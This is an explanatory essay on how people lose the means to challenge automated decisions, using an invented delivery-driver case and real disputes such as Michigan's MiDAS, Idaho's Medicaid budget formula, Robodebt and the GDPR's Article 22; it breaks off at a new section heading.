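# How people lose the means to object to AI systems, and what a working objection channel needs

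## What is an objection to an AI system, and who needs to be able to make one?

An objection to an AI system is a demand that whoever is responsible justify, change or stop a decision the system influenced, the rule behind that decision, or the use of the system. Organisations now use these systems to decide who keeps an account, who gets a job interview and how many hours of home care a disabled person receives. Many of these decisions are automated, meaning that software produces them, whether or not a person confirms the result. A decision system is contestable if the people it affects can challenge its results and get wrong ones changed.

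An invented case shows who is involved. Marta delivers parcels for an online platform. One morning she cannot log in and reads that the platform has closed her account for "irregular delivery activity". The platform's fraud-detection software compares the position of a driver's phone with the address on the parcel. In 11 of Marta's last 140 deliveries, her phone was more than 50 metres from the address when she marked the parcel as delivered, so the software rated her a probable fraudster. She had delivered all 140. The 11 were for a tower block where phone signals drift, and a ground-floor neighbour took some of them in.

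The firm that built the fraud model and sells it to delivery companies is the developer. The platform is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on or towards people. Customers who order through the platform are its users, and they may encounter the same software when they ask for a refund. Marta is a worker, whether her contract calls her an employee or an independent contractor. The neighbour is an outsider, someone the system affects who is not a user, employee or contractor of the deployer. The software has linked the neighbour's address to missing parcels, and drivers now see a fraud warning beside it. The neighbour doesn't know about the warning and has no account through which to ask about it.

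### The decision, the rule and the use of the system

Marta might object to a single decision by saying that she made the deliveries. She might object to the rule or model behind it by saying that a 50-metre limit is unfair to anyone who works among tall buildings. Or she might object to the system being used at all by saying that no company should end a person's livelihood based on a software score.

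Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe a typical system as a model that takes recorded facts *x* about a person and estimates the probability *p(x)* that the person has some property the deployer cares about, such as having committed fraud. The deployer acts when *p(x)* exceeds a threshold *τ*. Suppose the platform closes accounts above *τ* = 0.8. The recorded facts may be wrong, as when a phone reports a false position, or the estimate may be wrong. But even if both are right, a threshold of 0.8 means that some drivers will be falsely accused by design. Among 100 drivers with accurate scores just above the line, about 20 have not committed fraud. A reviewer who checks only whether the platform followed its own rule will confirm all 100 closures.

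The same paper gives the example of schools that use software to detect cheating. A student can deny that she cheated. She can also argue that the school's threshold exposes too many honest students to accusation, or that using generative AI in an exam should not count as an offence. Evidence about what she did in the exam settles the denial but is irrelevant to the other two arguments.

A channel that works well for single decisions can be useless for anything larger. An appeal is an objection to one decision, made through a set procedure that can reverse it. Even if the platform's appeals are excellent, and somebody looks at Marta's doorstep photographs and reopens her account within a day, the 50-metre limit stays. The next driver sent to the tower block loses an account too, and Marta may lose hers again in a month, because the person who read her appeal had no authority to change the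 model. To challenge the rule, she would need to know how many of the closed accounts belonged to honest drivers, and her file doesn't include that information. The neighbour can't use the appeals process at all, because there is no decision for them to appeal against.

Something similar happened in Arkansas, where the state used an algorithm to set home-care hours for people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nearly half of the recipients suffered substantial cuts. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 43 real disputes over AI systems, reports that officials granted exceptions to individual plaintiffs but resisted any audit or change of the algorithm. The state abandoned the algorithm only after lawsuits and a public outcry. Experts who took part in the research for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) said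 more generally that individual challenges mostly serve the individual and do little to change a system. They thought collective action, such as class actions, was more promising, but felt that the EU had not explored it enough.

Objections to the use of a system had mixed results in the same set of cases. In 2020 British students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had set their A-level grades, the school-leaving results that universities rely on, and the dispute ended within the year. Visible and organised opposition failed to end facial recognition on the São Paulo metro or Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Pi and colleagues attribute these failures to harm that had not yet happened and to demands that conflicted with an institution's core interests, whereas the exam authorities had an alternative ready. Their cases all come from academic studies, news reports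 or a database of AI incidents, so they provide little evidence about how quieter objections fare.

The natural moment to object to the use of a system is before anyone buys it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, 2025) points out that people outside a procurement process often have no clear way to challenge it, even when the buyer is a public body. Suppliers keep information confidential, and the buyer may not understand the product well enough to question it either.

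### Objection, recourse, explanation and feedback

Deployers offer people several things that resemble a chance to object. Recourse, the one researchers have studied most, is a set of steps a person can take to get a different result next time, on the assumption that the first decision was correct. If the platform tells Marta that she may reapply after 30 days and should then stand at the door until her phone registers the address, it has given her recourse. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the case of a job applicant who learns that one more internship would have earned an interview. Getting another internship is reasonable if the rejection was sound, but if it was a mistake, the applicant spends months making up for somebody else's error.

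The information people need for recourse is also the wrong kind for an objection. Huang and Grote note that recourse advice has to concern things a person can change, such as savings or work experience. Grounds for objecting often concern things that should never have counted, such as race or age, which a person usually cannot change. A rejected applicant might truthfully be told that another year's experience would have changed the result without ever being told that being white would have changed it too.

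An explanation gives a person material for an objection without being one. "Eleven of your deliveries ended more than 50 metres from the address" is an explanation. It lets Marta see what to dispute, but it commits the platform to nothing, and it does not show that 50 metres is a sensible limit. (How far technical explanations of a model's output can supply grounds for reversal is a matter of its own.)

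Feedback is weaker still. After closing the account, the platform might ask Marta to rate the experience from one to five. Somebody may use her answers to improve the software, or nobody may read them. Pi and colleagues distinguish contestation from feedback and consultation because a person who contests makes an explicit demand of an identifiable party and claims the standing to get an answer. They also distinguish it from quiet resistance. A driver who learns to trick the location check has solved a problem but hasn't asked anyone to account for it.

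Scholars disagree about who should have to prove what. Huang and Grote argue that the person who contests a decision has to detect the error in it, while developers and deployers have to show that the model as a whole is reliable. Hirsbrunner and colleagues want the operator to bear the burden of proof in the individual dispute as well. Marta's case supports their view, at least where the deployer holds the records. She can produce photographs, but the platform has the location logs and the records of the software's past mistakes.

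### What makes a procedure fair

Lawyers worked on the problem of challenging official decisions long before software made any. The classical elements of a fair procedure are notice that a decision is coming or has been made, the reasons for it, a hearing at which the person can answer, an impartial decider, and a remedy if the challenge succeeds. The US judge Henry Friendly drew up a well-known longer list for government agencies in *Some Kind of Hearing* (Friendly, 1975), which lawyers still cite. As Ballotpedia reproduces it, the list includes the right to know the opposing evidence and question opposing witnesses, a decision based only on the evidence presented, and a written record.

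Few decisions need all of that. Administrative Law Matters' *The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law*, a legal commentary, gives the example of a student who might have no right to a lawyer when disputing a grade but might well have one when facing a plagiarism charge. By the same reasoning, a refused refund may need only a short message and a prompt reply, but the loss of Marta's income needs more than that.

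The UK Supreme Court considered why people should be heard in *Booth v Parole Board* (2013), usually known as *Osborn*, a case about three prisoners who wanted to appear in person before the board that decides on release. Lower courts had treated fair procedure mainly as a means to better decisions. Lord Reed, who wrote the judgment, agreed that it has this use, because the decider receives all the relevant information and tests it. Marta, for example, knows about the signal in the tower block, while the software's log contains only coordinates.

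Lord Reed added two further reasons. One is respect for the person, who is likely to feel a sense of injustice if they have no say in a decision with serious consequences. He cited research in which prisoners described frustration, anger and despair at procedures they thought unfair, with effects on their motivation and their respect for authority. The other is restraint on power, because an official who has to listen to people with something relevant to say is more likely to act as the law intends. Objections can restrain a private company in a similar way. If the platform's contract allows it to close accounts only for fraud but nobody can dispute a closure, then in practice any account the software flags is treated as fraudulent.

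Three decades of research on people's sense of fairness, which MacCoun (2005) reviews, supports the point about respect. People care deeply about how a decision is made, even when they lose or the process is slow and costly. It matters a great deal to them that they can tell their story and are treated with dignity. A deployer could therefore earn some goodwill by employing sympathetic listeners with no authority to change anything, so satisfied complainants are poor evidence that a procedure works. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that the second look must not be just for show.

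Friendly had government agencies in mind, and *Osborn* concerned a public board, but Marta's platform is a private company. The underlying idea is that people about to suffer from a decision should be allowed to know why and respond. Yeazell (1986), in *Fair Hearing*, observed that this idea had already spread to many institutions that no constitution required to follow it. The reasons for it apply in Marta's case, whether or not the law obliges the platform to follow it.

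### Leaving and complaining

Not everyone who dislikes an AI system needs a formal way to object. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people dissatisfied with a company, an organisation or a state have two basic options, which he called exit (leaving) and voice (speaking up to try to change it). Customers can often leave easily, while speaking up takes time and effort and may achieve nothing. For example, a listener annoyed by a music service's recommendations can cancel the subscription. The company may learn something from losing customers, but it will not learn what was wrong.

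Leaving can also weaken those who stay. In Hirschman's example of a declining public school, the parents who care most about quality, and could say exactly what has gone wrong, move their children to private schools. The public school loses its best critics and has no financial reason to improve. Leaving and objecting do not always compete, though. Hirschman later acknowledged that mass departures from East Germany in 1989 helped prompt those who remained to protest.

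Voice matters most where exit is difficult or impossible. A person on disability benefits cannot take her claim to a rival state. Marta could try another platform, if one operates in her town and does not buy the same fraud model, but she cannot bargain by threatening to leave, because the platform has already removed her. The neighbour never joined anything and so has nothing to leave. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a teaching summary of the book, describes being unable either to leave or to speak up as a sign of oppression. Oppression is a strong word for a parcel dispute, but it is a fair one when someone loses home care because of a formula and can find nobody to ask about it.

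### When a route to object is open

Putting the elements of fair procedure in the order in which a person meets them gives a practical test. A route is open only if the person can:

1. learn of the decision;
2. obtain the grounds for it, in enough detail to answer them;
3. reach someone who will accept the objection;
4. get a hearing from someone able to change the result;
5. receive a remedy if the objection succeeds.

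An objection fails if any one of these steps fails. A detailed explanation doesn't help Marta if the only contact address sends automatic replies. Human review, in which a person reconsiders an automated decision, fails at the fourth step if the reviewer isn't allowed to depart from the score, or never would. In *Osborn* the court warned the Parole Board against a predisposition to favour the official account of events, and that warning extends easily to fraud scores.

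Other writers have proposed similar sequences. Hirsbrunner and colleagues describe a model by Lyons and colleagues in which a person is notified of the decision, notified of the right to contest it, given an explanation, and given a way to trigger a review. The model ends at the review, so a person could win and still get no remedy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* includes a remedy and calls for prompt, impartial reconsideration. Speed belongs in the fifth step because reopening Marta's account after she has missed three months' rent is a poor remedy.

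The test does not require that the person win. In *Osborn*, a prisoner's claim to a hearing depended neither on his chances of release nor on showing that the earlier decision was wrong. Huang and Grote likewise ask only for enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to start a review, which is less than the evidence needed to overturn the decision.

The test also has to be run separately for each target and each person. When someone objects to a rule, the "decision" in the first step is the adoption of that rule. When someone objects to the system's use, it is the choice to buy the system or switch it on. A platform that reopens Marta's account within a day passes the test for the account closure. The same platform fails the test for the 50-metre limit if it will not disclose how often the limit catches honest drivers, and it fails at the first step for the neighbour.

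## How do deployment practices close the routes to objection?

Some people usually drop out at each of the five steps, and the losses compound, even though deployers rarely announce that nobody may object. Suppose a platform like Marta's makes 10,000 wrong decisions in a year. In this invented example, 70% of the people affected learn of the decision. Of those, 60% obtain usable grounds, and half of that group reach someone who accepts an objection. Half of these get a hearing from someone able to change the result, and 60% of the people heard receive a remedy. The platform corrects only 630 of the 10,000 decisions, although no single step loses more than half of the people who reach it.

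| Step | Pass rate | People left after it | Corrected if this step alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of the decision | 70% | 7,000 | 900 |
| Obtain the grounds | 60% | 4,200 | 1,050 |
| Reach someone who accepts the objection | 50% | 2,100 | 1,260 |
| Get a hearing from someone with authority | 50% | 1,050 | 1,260 |
| Receive a remedy | 60% | 630 | 1,050 |

Even the best single repair leaves 8,740 wrong decisions in place. The largest group, 3,000 people, drops out at the first step, but perfect notice would get decisions corrected for only 270 more people, because most of those newly informed would drop out later. Raising every step to 90% would correct about 5,900 decisions. In reality, the steps also affect each other. Someone who misses a letter because of illness or poor English will probably struggle with the form too, so better notice alone would achieve less than the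 table suggests.

The platform would see only the 2,100 objections that reach it. It could easily mistake the silence of the other 7,900 people for acceptance.

### Undisclosed use

People cannot dispute a decision they don't know about. *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (2026), a paper from the digital-rights group Masaar, describes the case of iTutorGroup, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued over its hiring software. The commission alleged that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, including more than 200 qualified applicants. The company settled for US$365,000 in 2023. According to the commission's complaint, one rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and received an interview. Few people test a rejection this way, and to everyone else, a rejection by an age filter looks the same as a rejection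 by a manager who read the application.

Outsiders have even less information. The New York police at first denied any institutional relationship with Clearview AI, a company that sells facial-recognition searches. Pi and colleagues note that investigative reporters later contradicted the denial. Someone the software had wrongly matched to a suspect would have had no reason to ask about it.

Telling a job applicant that software made the decision costs almost nothing, so saving money is a poor explanation for not doing it. Some deployers probably never thought of it, and others may expect notices to bring complaints.

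### Secret rules and missing records

A person who knows about the decision still needs enough information to challenge it. Houston's school district judged teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model that estimates how much a teacher has raised pupils' test scores. Teachers could not check their EVAAS scores because the model was the supplier's trade secret. Their union sued in 2014, and in 2017 the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who had no way to challenge them.

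The US insurer UnitedHealth made a similar argument in a class action over care it had refused to pay for, saying the plaintiffs did not need broad access to the details of its algorithm. Pi and colleagues report that in September 2025 a judge refused to limit the evidence the company had to hand over.

There is a case for some secrecy. If Marta's platform published its 50-metre limit, a dishonest driver could mark parcels as delivered from 49 metres away. That is a reason to keep the limit off the website, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a driver who has lost her account because of it, particularly if she agrees not to pass it on.

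Records can also be missing without anyone hiding them. Masaar points out that a rejected applicant has no record of which version of the system assessed the application or which facts it used. The deployer may not have one either. Suppose Marta's platform updates its fraud model every week and keeps only the latest version. By the time she objects, nobody can rerun the decision that closed her account. Masaar proposes that a company's responsibility should grow with its control over the system and with its exclusive access to the evidence. Under that standard, the platform could not use gaps in its own records as a defense against her objection.

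### Nobody to ask

Automation often saves money by removing front-line staff, including the people who answer the telephone and those who could recognise a mistake before it became a decision. The loss of telephone staff affects people locked out of Meta accounts. Michigan's unemployment agency lost both kinds of staff.

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to detect fraudulent claims. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the contract was worth more than US$47 million and that the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud. The software looked for claims in which the worker's information did not match the employer's. It then sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox that many recipients had no reason to check, and allowed ten days for a reply. The person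 was then sent a letter accusing them of fraud.

The accused had 30 days to appeal. After that the finding became final, and the agency could take money from wages and tax refunds without going to court. Besides repaying the alleged overpayment, the accused owed a penalty of four times that amount, plus interest. In 2014 the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times the yearly average, according to the broadcaster Michigan Public (2015).

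Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) reports that officials said at the time that the system saved money, streamlined the work and rooted out fraud. The University of Michigan (2024) also lists raising revenue among the state's aims.

Later reviews found different error rates because they covered different cases. The often-quoted 93% comes from the first batch, in which reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). A document before the Maryland General Assembly gives a rate of 85% for all 40,195 cases that the computer decided alone. Staff had played some part in roughly 28,000 other cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*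 (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed about half of these and overturned 47.5% of those reviewed. That error rate is still bad, but it is lower than the rate for cases decided by computer alone, although the two groups may have differed in ways other than staff involvement.

Only about 7% of the accused appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency counted 4,955 fraud cases that ended in an appeal and 62,784 in which the person never sought one. Those who appealed usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found fraud confirmed in only 8% of appeals. The auditor also found that poor notice had kept people from appealing in time.

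The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, but compensation took much longer. The state repaid the money it had seized but fought against paying further damages (Michigan Public, 2022). Its lawyers argued that no specific law allowed the victims to sue. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), and Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that a right nobody can enforce is "a mere hope" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2022).

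In January 2024, a Michigan court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement over a computer system that had wrongly accused about 40,000 people. About 3,000 people share the money, after waiting nearly nine years. The agency's director said the lawsuit had exposed the system's limits and promised that a replacement would be fully working in 2025 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

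### Reviewers who cannot change the result

Some deployers do provide a person to hear objections but give that person no power over the outcome. The support worker who answers Marta might be able to read out her fraud score and have no button to override it. (Rubber-stamping, in which a reviewer merely confirms the output, can happen even where the button exists.)

Idaho ran a system of this kind for adults with developmental disabilities. Medicaid paid for their support at home, and software set a yearly limit on what each person could spend. After the state cut their budgets, some of them sued in 2012 in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint*, which the group posted in 2019, alleges cuts of up to 42%.

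The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the method. An assessor visited each person and ticked boxes about needs such as help with eating or using the toilet. Software then converted the answers into a dollar amount. For one plaintiff, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach a total.

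The state had started with 3,512 people's records to build this formula, but so many were faulty or incomplete that the software could use only 733. One record showed a budget of $24 million. The health department answered that the remaining sample was statistically large enough and that the average participant spent less than the limit. The judge replied that averages did not help people whose limits were too low. The department's staff estimated that this group made up 10% to 15% of roughly 3,600 participants.

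Idaho once had a step that caught such errors. A staff member reconsidered the software's figure, and 62% of the budgets reviewed this way rose. The department abolished that step, leaving an informal review by a manager, who could raise a budget only for "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. Participants received no reasons for a refusal. They could then go to a hearing officer, who could uphold the decision or send it back but could not change a budget or approve a service the department had rejected.

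Participants also could not bring the key evidence to the hearing. The budget depended partly on a scoring booklet of about 20 pages, and an assessor who misjudged an ability or added up the points wrongly could change the budget by thousands of dollars. The department kept the booklet out of hearings because the publisher held the copyright. The publisher feared losing sales and said people who saw the questions would prepare for them. The court found that neither concern justified the ban, since the department could release only the scoring pages and restrict their use.

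Most of these people also could not appeal without help. A service coordinator testified that preparing a case took hours, that hearings usually lasted two to four hours, and that most of her clients could not read the notice. The department said it expected participants' planning teams and guardians to help. But 859 participants had no guardian and lived with no close relative, and the department paid nobody for work on appeals. When a lawyer asked how the department made sure these people's appeals were filed, a manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

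Secrecy had delayed the case from the start. The state first called the budget formula a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho. The Associated Press (2016) reported that the state later offered to show the formula to the original 12 plaintiffs if they promised to keep it confidential, and they refused. Pi and colleagues credit the breakthrough to a new argument, that the state had denied the plaintiffs a fair chance to contest the formula's results because they could not examine it. The court agreed in 2016. A settlement the next year promised a new budget tool and, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, entitled participants to clearer notices and copies of their assessments.

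The new tool is still not in place. The parties aimed for 2019, and the court later set a deadline of June 2022, which the department missed. The department had chosen an assessment called SIS-A, whose publisher refused to let participants see the user's manual "under any circumstances". The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) notes that the publisher was selling the manual on its own website. The court said the secrecy plan "defies logic" (quoted in ACLU of Idaho, *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, 2025) and told the department to disclose the manual to participants who asked for it in an appeal, or find another supplier (Lutz, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*, 2023). The publisher stopped working with Idaho.

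In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the department in contempt (*Memorandum Decision & Order*, 2025). The department blamed conditions attached to federal pandemic money, the publisher's refusal and the plaintiffs' objections to its plans. The judge accepted that it had made serious efforts and that nobody had foreseen the trouble over the manual, including the plaintiffs' own lawyers, who had helped evaluate the tool. But he faulted the department for postponing the launch on its own instead of asking for more time, and ordered it to pay one year of the lawyers' monitoring fees.

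The judge admitted that federal courts "aren't at their best" in supervising such agreements. By September 2025 the state had narrowed the choice to three assessments and expected to pick one by the end of the year, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. A January 2026 overview in the Idaho Legislature's records, *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview*, describes the department as back at "square one" and suggests withdrawing money that legislators had approved in 2022 for services under the settlement.

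### Remedies that come late or help only one person

Fourteen years of litigation were bearable for Idaho's participants because their budgets were protected from cuts. While the dispute lasts, each person's budget stays at the highest level it has reached since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. Lawyers call this suspensive effect, which means that a decision does not take effect while an objection to it is pending. It puts the cost of delay on the deployer, but the state may pay for years for budgets that a fair formula would have reduced.

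When an agency collects money before it has dealt with an objection, the person objecting pays for the delay. In *Saunders*, a later class action against Michigan's unemployment agency, workers disputed having to repay benefits before the agency had dealt with their protests and appeals. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a $55 million fund for them. The case also led to a pause in collections, which ended in September 2025, with waivers available to people who could not pay, according to TNCP News' *UIA notifies claimants collections will resume this month on overpaid benefits* (2025).

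Delay can also favour a deployer by letting it continue a contested practice during an appeal. The French data-protection authority fined Amazon €32 million in January 2024 for intrusive monitoring of warehouse workers. Pi and colleagues report that Amazon continued the practices while it appealed.

A prompt remedy can also leave the rule unchanged. This happened on a large scale under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019. To find and recover overpaid social security benefits, the government compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. Where it lacked details, it spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights.

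In an invented example, a man earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses his job, and correctly claims benefits from January to June. Averaging his pay over the year gives him an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when he earned nothing, so the system calculates that he owes money. To disprove the debt, he has to find payslips that may be years old. Michigan's agency had made much the same mistake. In 72% of the reversals in its 2017 review, it had averaged wages that were reported quarterly.

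Some Australians took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, and won. Several rulings found that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department dropped or recalculated those people's debts and did not challenge the rulings. It could keep using averaging on others because decisions at the tribunal's first level did not bind it in other cases. Those decisions were also unpublished, so other people who received debt notices could not read why the method was wrong. If the department had appealed, the cases could have led to a public ruling, and eventually to a Federal Court judgment that it would have had to follow everywhere.

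Any deployer can keep a bad rule in this way, and its appeal statistics will look generous.

The route reopened in November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court test case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A class action settled in 2021, and its members received about A$112 million the next year. SBS notes that a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, then uncovered evidence that the settlement had not taken into account. The lawyers appealed against their own settlement in September 2024, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral".

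The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) also told group members that they would get nothing unless they first registered by 6 March 2026. The court's process later extended this deadline to 15 May for latecomers.

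The scheme had wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people, but about 125,000 registered. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. An anti-corruption investigation of six people was still open in late 2025, according to the Mansfield Courier.

### Contract terms that close the courts

Class actions gave people in Michigan, Idaho and Australia a way to object again, but private companies can often prevent such suits in advance through their contracts. A compulsory arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a class-action waiver stops people from bringing their claims together. The US Supreme Court enforced such terms against consumers in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) and against employees in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018).

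The waiver does the most damage when many people each lose a little. Say Marta lost $400 in earnings before the platform restored her account, and a lawyer would charge $3,000, so suing alone would make no financial sense. Ten thousand drivers with the same complaint would have $4 million at stake, enough to pay for a lawyer and for an expert to examine the fraud model. Without a joint claim, probably nobody will examine the model.

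Companies defend arbitration as quicker and cheaper than court, and it may be for a simple dispute about one delivery. But the proceedings are usually private, and a win for one driver does not oblige the company to treat the next one differently. The Australian tribunal had the same weakness. Workers' lawyers have found a partial answer in filing thousands of individual claims at once. In *Abernathy v. DoorDash* (2020), a federal judge in California ordered the delivery company to arbitrate separately with more than 5,000 couriers, as its own contract required.

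Terms of service also commonly name the courts that may hear a dispute and the law that applies. Pi and colleagues observe that companies use these clauses to steer disputes to places that favour the company. A user in Lisbon with a good claim may not pursue it if the case has to be heard in California.

Non-disclosure agreements hinder objectors by silencing other people who know the relevant facts. In Peculiar, a small town in Missouri, a developer's agreements prevented elected representatives from telling residents the details of a planned data centre. Residents could still protest, and the project did not go ahead, but they began without those details. A confidential settlement similarly leaves the next claimant to discover the same fault independently.

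A contract can also block an objection to the use of a system. Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government does not allow the company to withdraw its services, so even managers who agreed with the protesting employees could not simply have stopped providing them.

All of this binds only people who accepted the terms. Marta's neighbour never accepted them, so the neighbour could go straight to court, but doesn't know about the warning.

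### Why England's exam algorithm lasted only days

People who disputed their A-level grades in England in August 2020 faced almost none of these obstacles. Exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, and the regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of those grades, and pupils at state schools were worse affected. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust" and "dependable". Within days the government withdrew them and restored the teachers' grades.

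All the students got their results at about the same time, and many could see that their grades were lower than their teachers had expected. They also knew whom to blame. The government had the authority to change all the grades together, and the replacement grades already existed, whereas Idaho had to design a new formula. The people accused in Michigan received their letters one by one over nearly two years, and each had reason to think that the mistake was theirs alone.

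Pi and colleagues tried to explain such differences across their 43 disputes. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit" and got 296 results, then added cases from two earlier academic studies and from the news. Removing duplicates and weak matches left 87 candidates. They kept those in which identifiable people had made a concrete demand of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new patterns. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed evidence, and settled these by discussion.

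Five factors recurred in how the disputes turned out:

- whether people could point to a definite harm and say who had caused it;
- whether they had allies and publicity;
- what it would cost the institution to give way, and whether it had an alternative;
- whether anybody could enforce a change;
- how the challengers framed the problem.

Meeting one requirement of an objection channel well did not make up for missing another. For example, European data-protection authorities have fined Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million for well-documented violations, but it has largely avoided paying because it has no offices or assets in the EU. Enforcement also tends to matter more as a dispute goes on, as the Idaho plaintiffs found after they won.

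The researchers acknowledge that this method leaves out quieter objections. It would miss most of the 7,900 people in the invented example who never got an objection accepted. The study is good evidence of what organisations do once an objection becomes public, but it doesn't show how often people give up before then.

Organisations respond in six ways. They defended the algorithm in 20 of the 43 disputes, by a count of the study's case table. Arkansas officials, for instance, called their home-care formula "much more objective" than human judgement. In 16 disputes they avoided scrutiny, for example by claiming trade secrets. Some organisations deny responsibility. After a customer relied on wrong fare advice from Air Canada's website chatbot, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, said that its clients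 made the hiring decisions. Others deny or play down the harm. A vice-president of a US eating-disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot, which the charity later had to shut down.

Deployers restricted the right to challenge in nine disputes. Arkansas argued in court that home-care recipients had to complete the state's own appeals procedure before they could sue, but the state's supreme court rejected this. The remaining response is to make small concessions and delay the large ones. The cases are not a random sample, so these counts are weak evidence of how common each response is among deployers generally.

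### Intended closures and by-products of saving money

Some of these practices close routes to objection as an unintended side effect of saving money or effort. Michigan's agency wanted to spend less on investigators and postage. A platform that keeps only the current version of its model is probably saving effort, and support staff are quicker to train if they have no override button. More money or better planning could reopen these routes.

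Arbitration clauses, class-action waivers and non-disclosure agreements are different because their purpose is to control where people can bring a complaint or what they can say. Deployers usually won't give them up without a law or strong bargaining pressure. Trade-secret claims fall in between. The publisher of Idaho's assessment wanted to protect a product and was willing to close off appeals to do so, while the state faced conflicting demands from the publisher and the court.

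The department's decisions not to appeal its Robodebt losses are harder to classify. Dropping one small debt is a sensible way to save legal costs, but after several rulings had rejected the same method for the same reason, the department could no longer treat each loss as a separate mistake.

A deployer's response to a known problem is better evidence of its intentions than the system's original design. Michigan stopped its fully automated findings in less than two years. Idaho abolished budget reconsideration knowing that most reconsidered budgets went up. It had also planned to test its budget formula regularly, but a programme manager testified that after participants sued, legal advice led the department to stop testing and improving the formula.

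## Which legal rights to object exist, and how far do they reach?

Some laws give people rights against automated decisions in almost any industry. The European Union has had such a law since 2018. Britain loosened its version in 2026, and rules in Colorado and California are due to start in January 2027. Each excludes many people who might want to object.

### The EU's right to contest automated decisions

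The EU's main law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a job or a benefit qualifies, but losing a €5 refund probably doesn't.

A deployer may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the deployer relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards, which may differ from these. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

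Suppose Marta, the parcel driver, works in the EU and nobody looked at her case before the platform closed her account. The platform would probably argue that automated fraud checks are necessary for its contract with her. Even if that is right, she can demand that a person reconsider the closure, and the platform normally has a month to tell her what it has done about her request. Her demand doesn't oblige the platform to reopen the account in the meantime.

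To enforce the right, she can complain for free to her national data-protection authority, which can fine the platform up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. She can also sue the platform for compensation for any damage.

The word "solely" is the main weakness of Article 22, because a deployer can say that a person made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this defence in *SCHUFA* (2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked the agency to explain the score and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision.

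The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman would have had no one to question. The bank could not explain a score it had bought, and the agency would not have owed her an explanation because it would not have counted as making a decision.

The ruling prevents a deployer and its supplier from each holding the other responsible for the decision, but it leaves open how heavily the deployer must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. In *SCHUFA*, the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. A bank that departs from the score in a third of cases has a better argument that its staff make the decisions.

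### The right to learn how a decision was made

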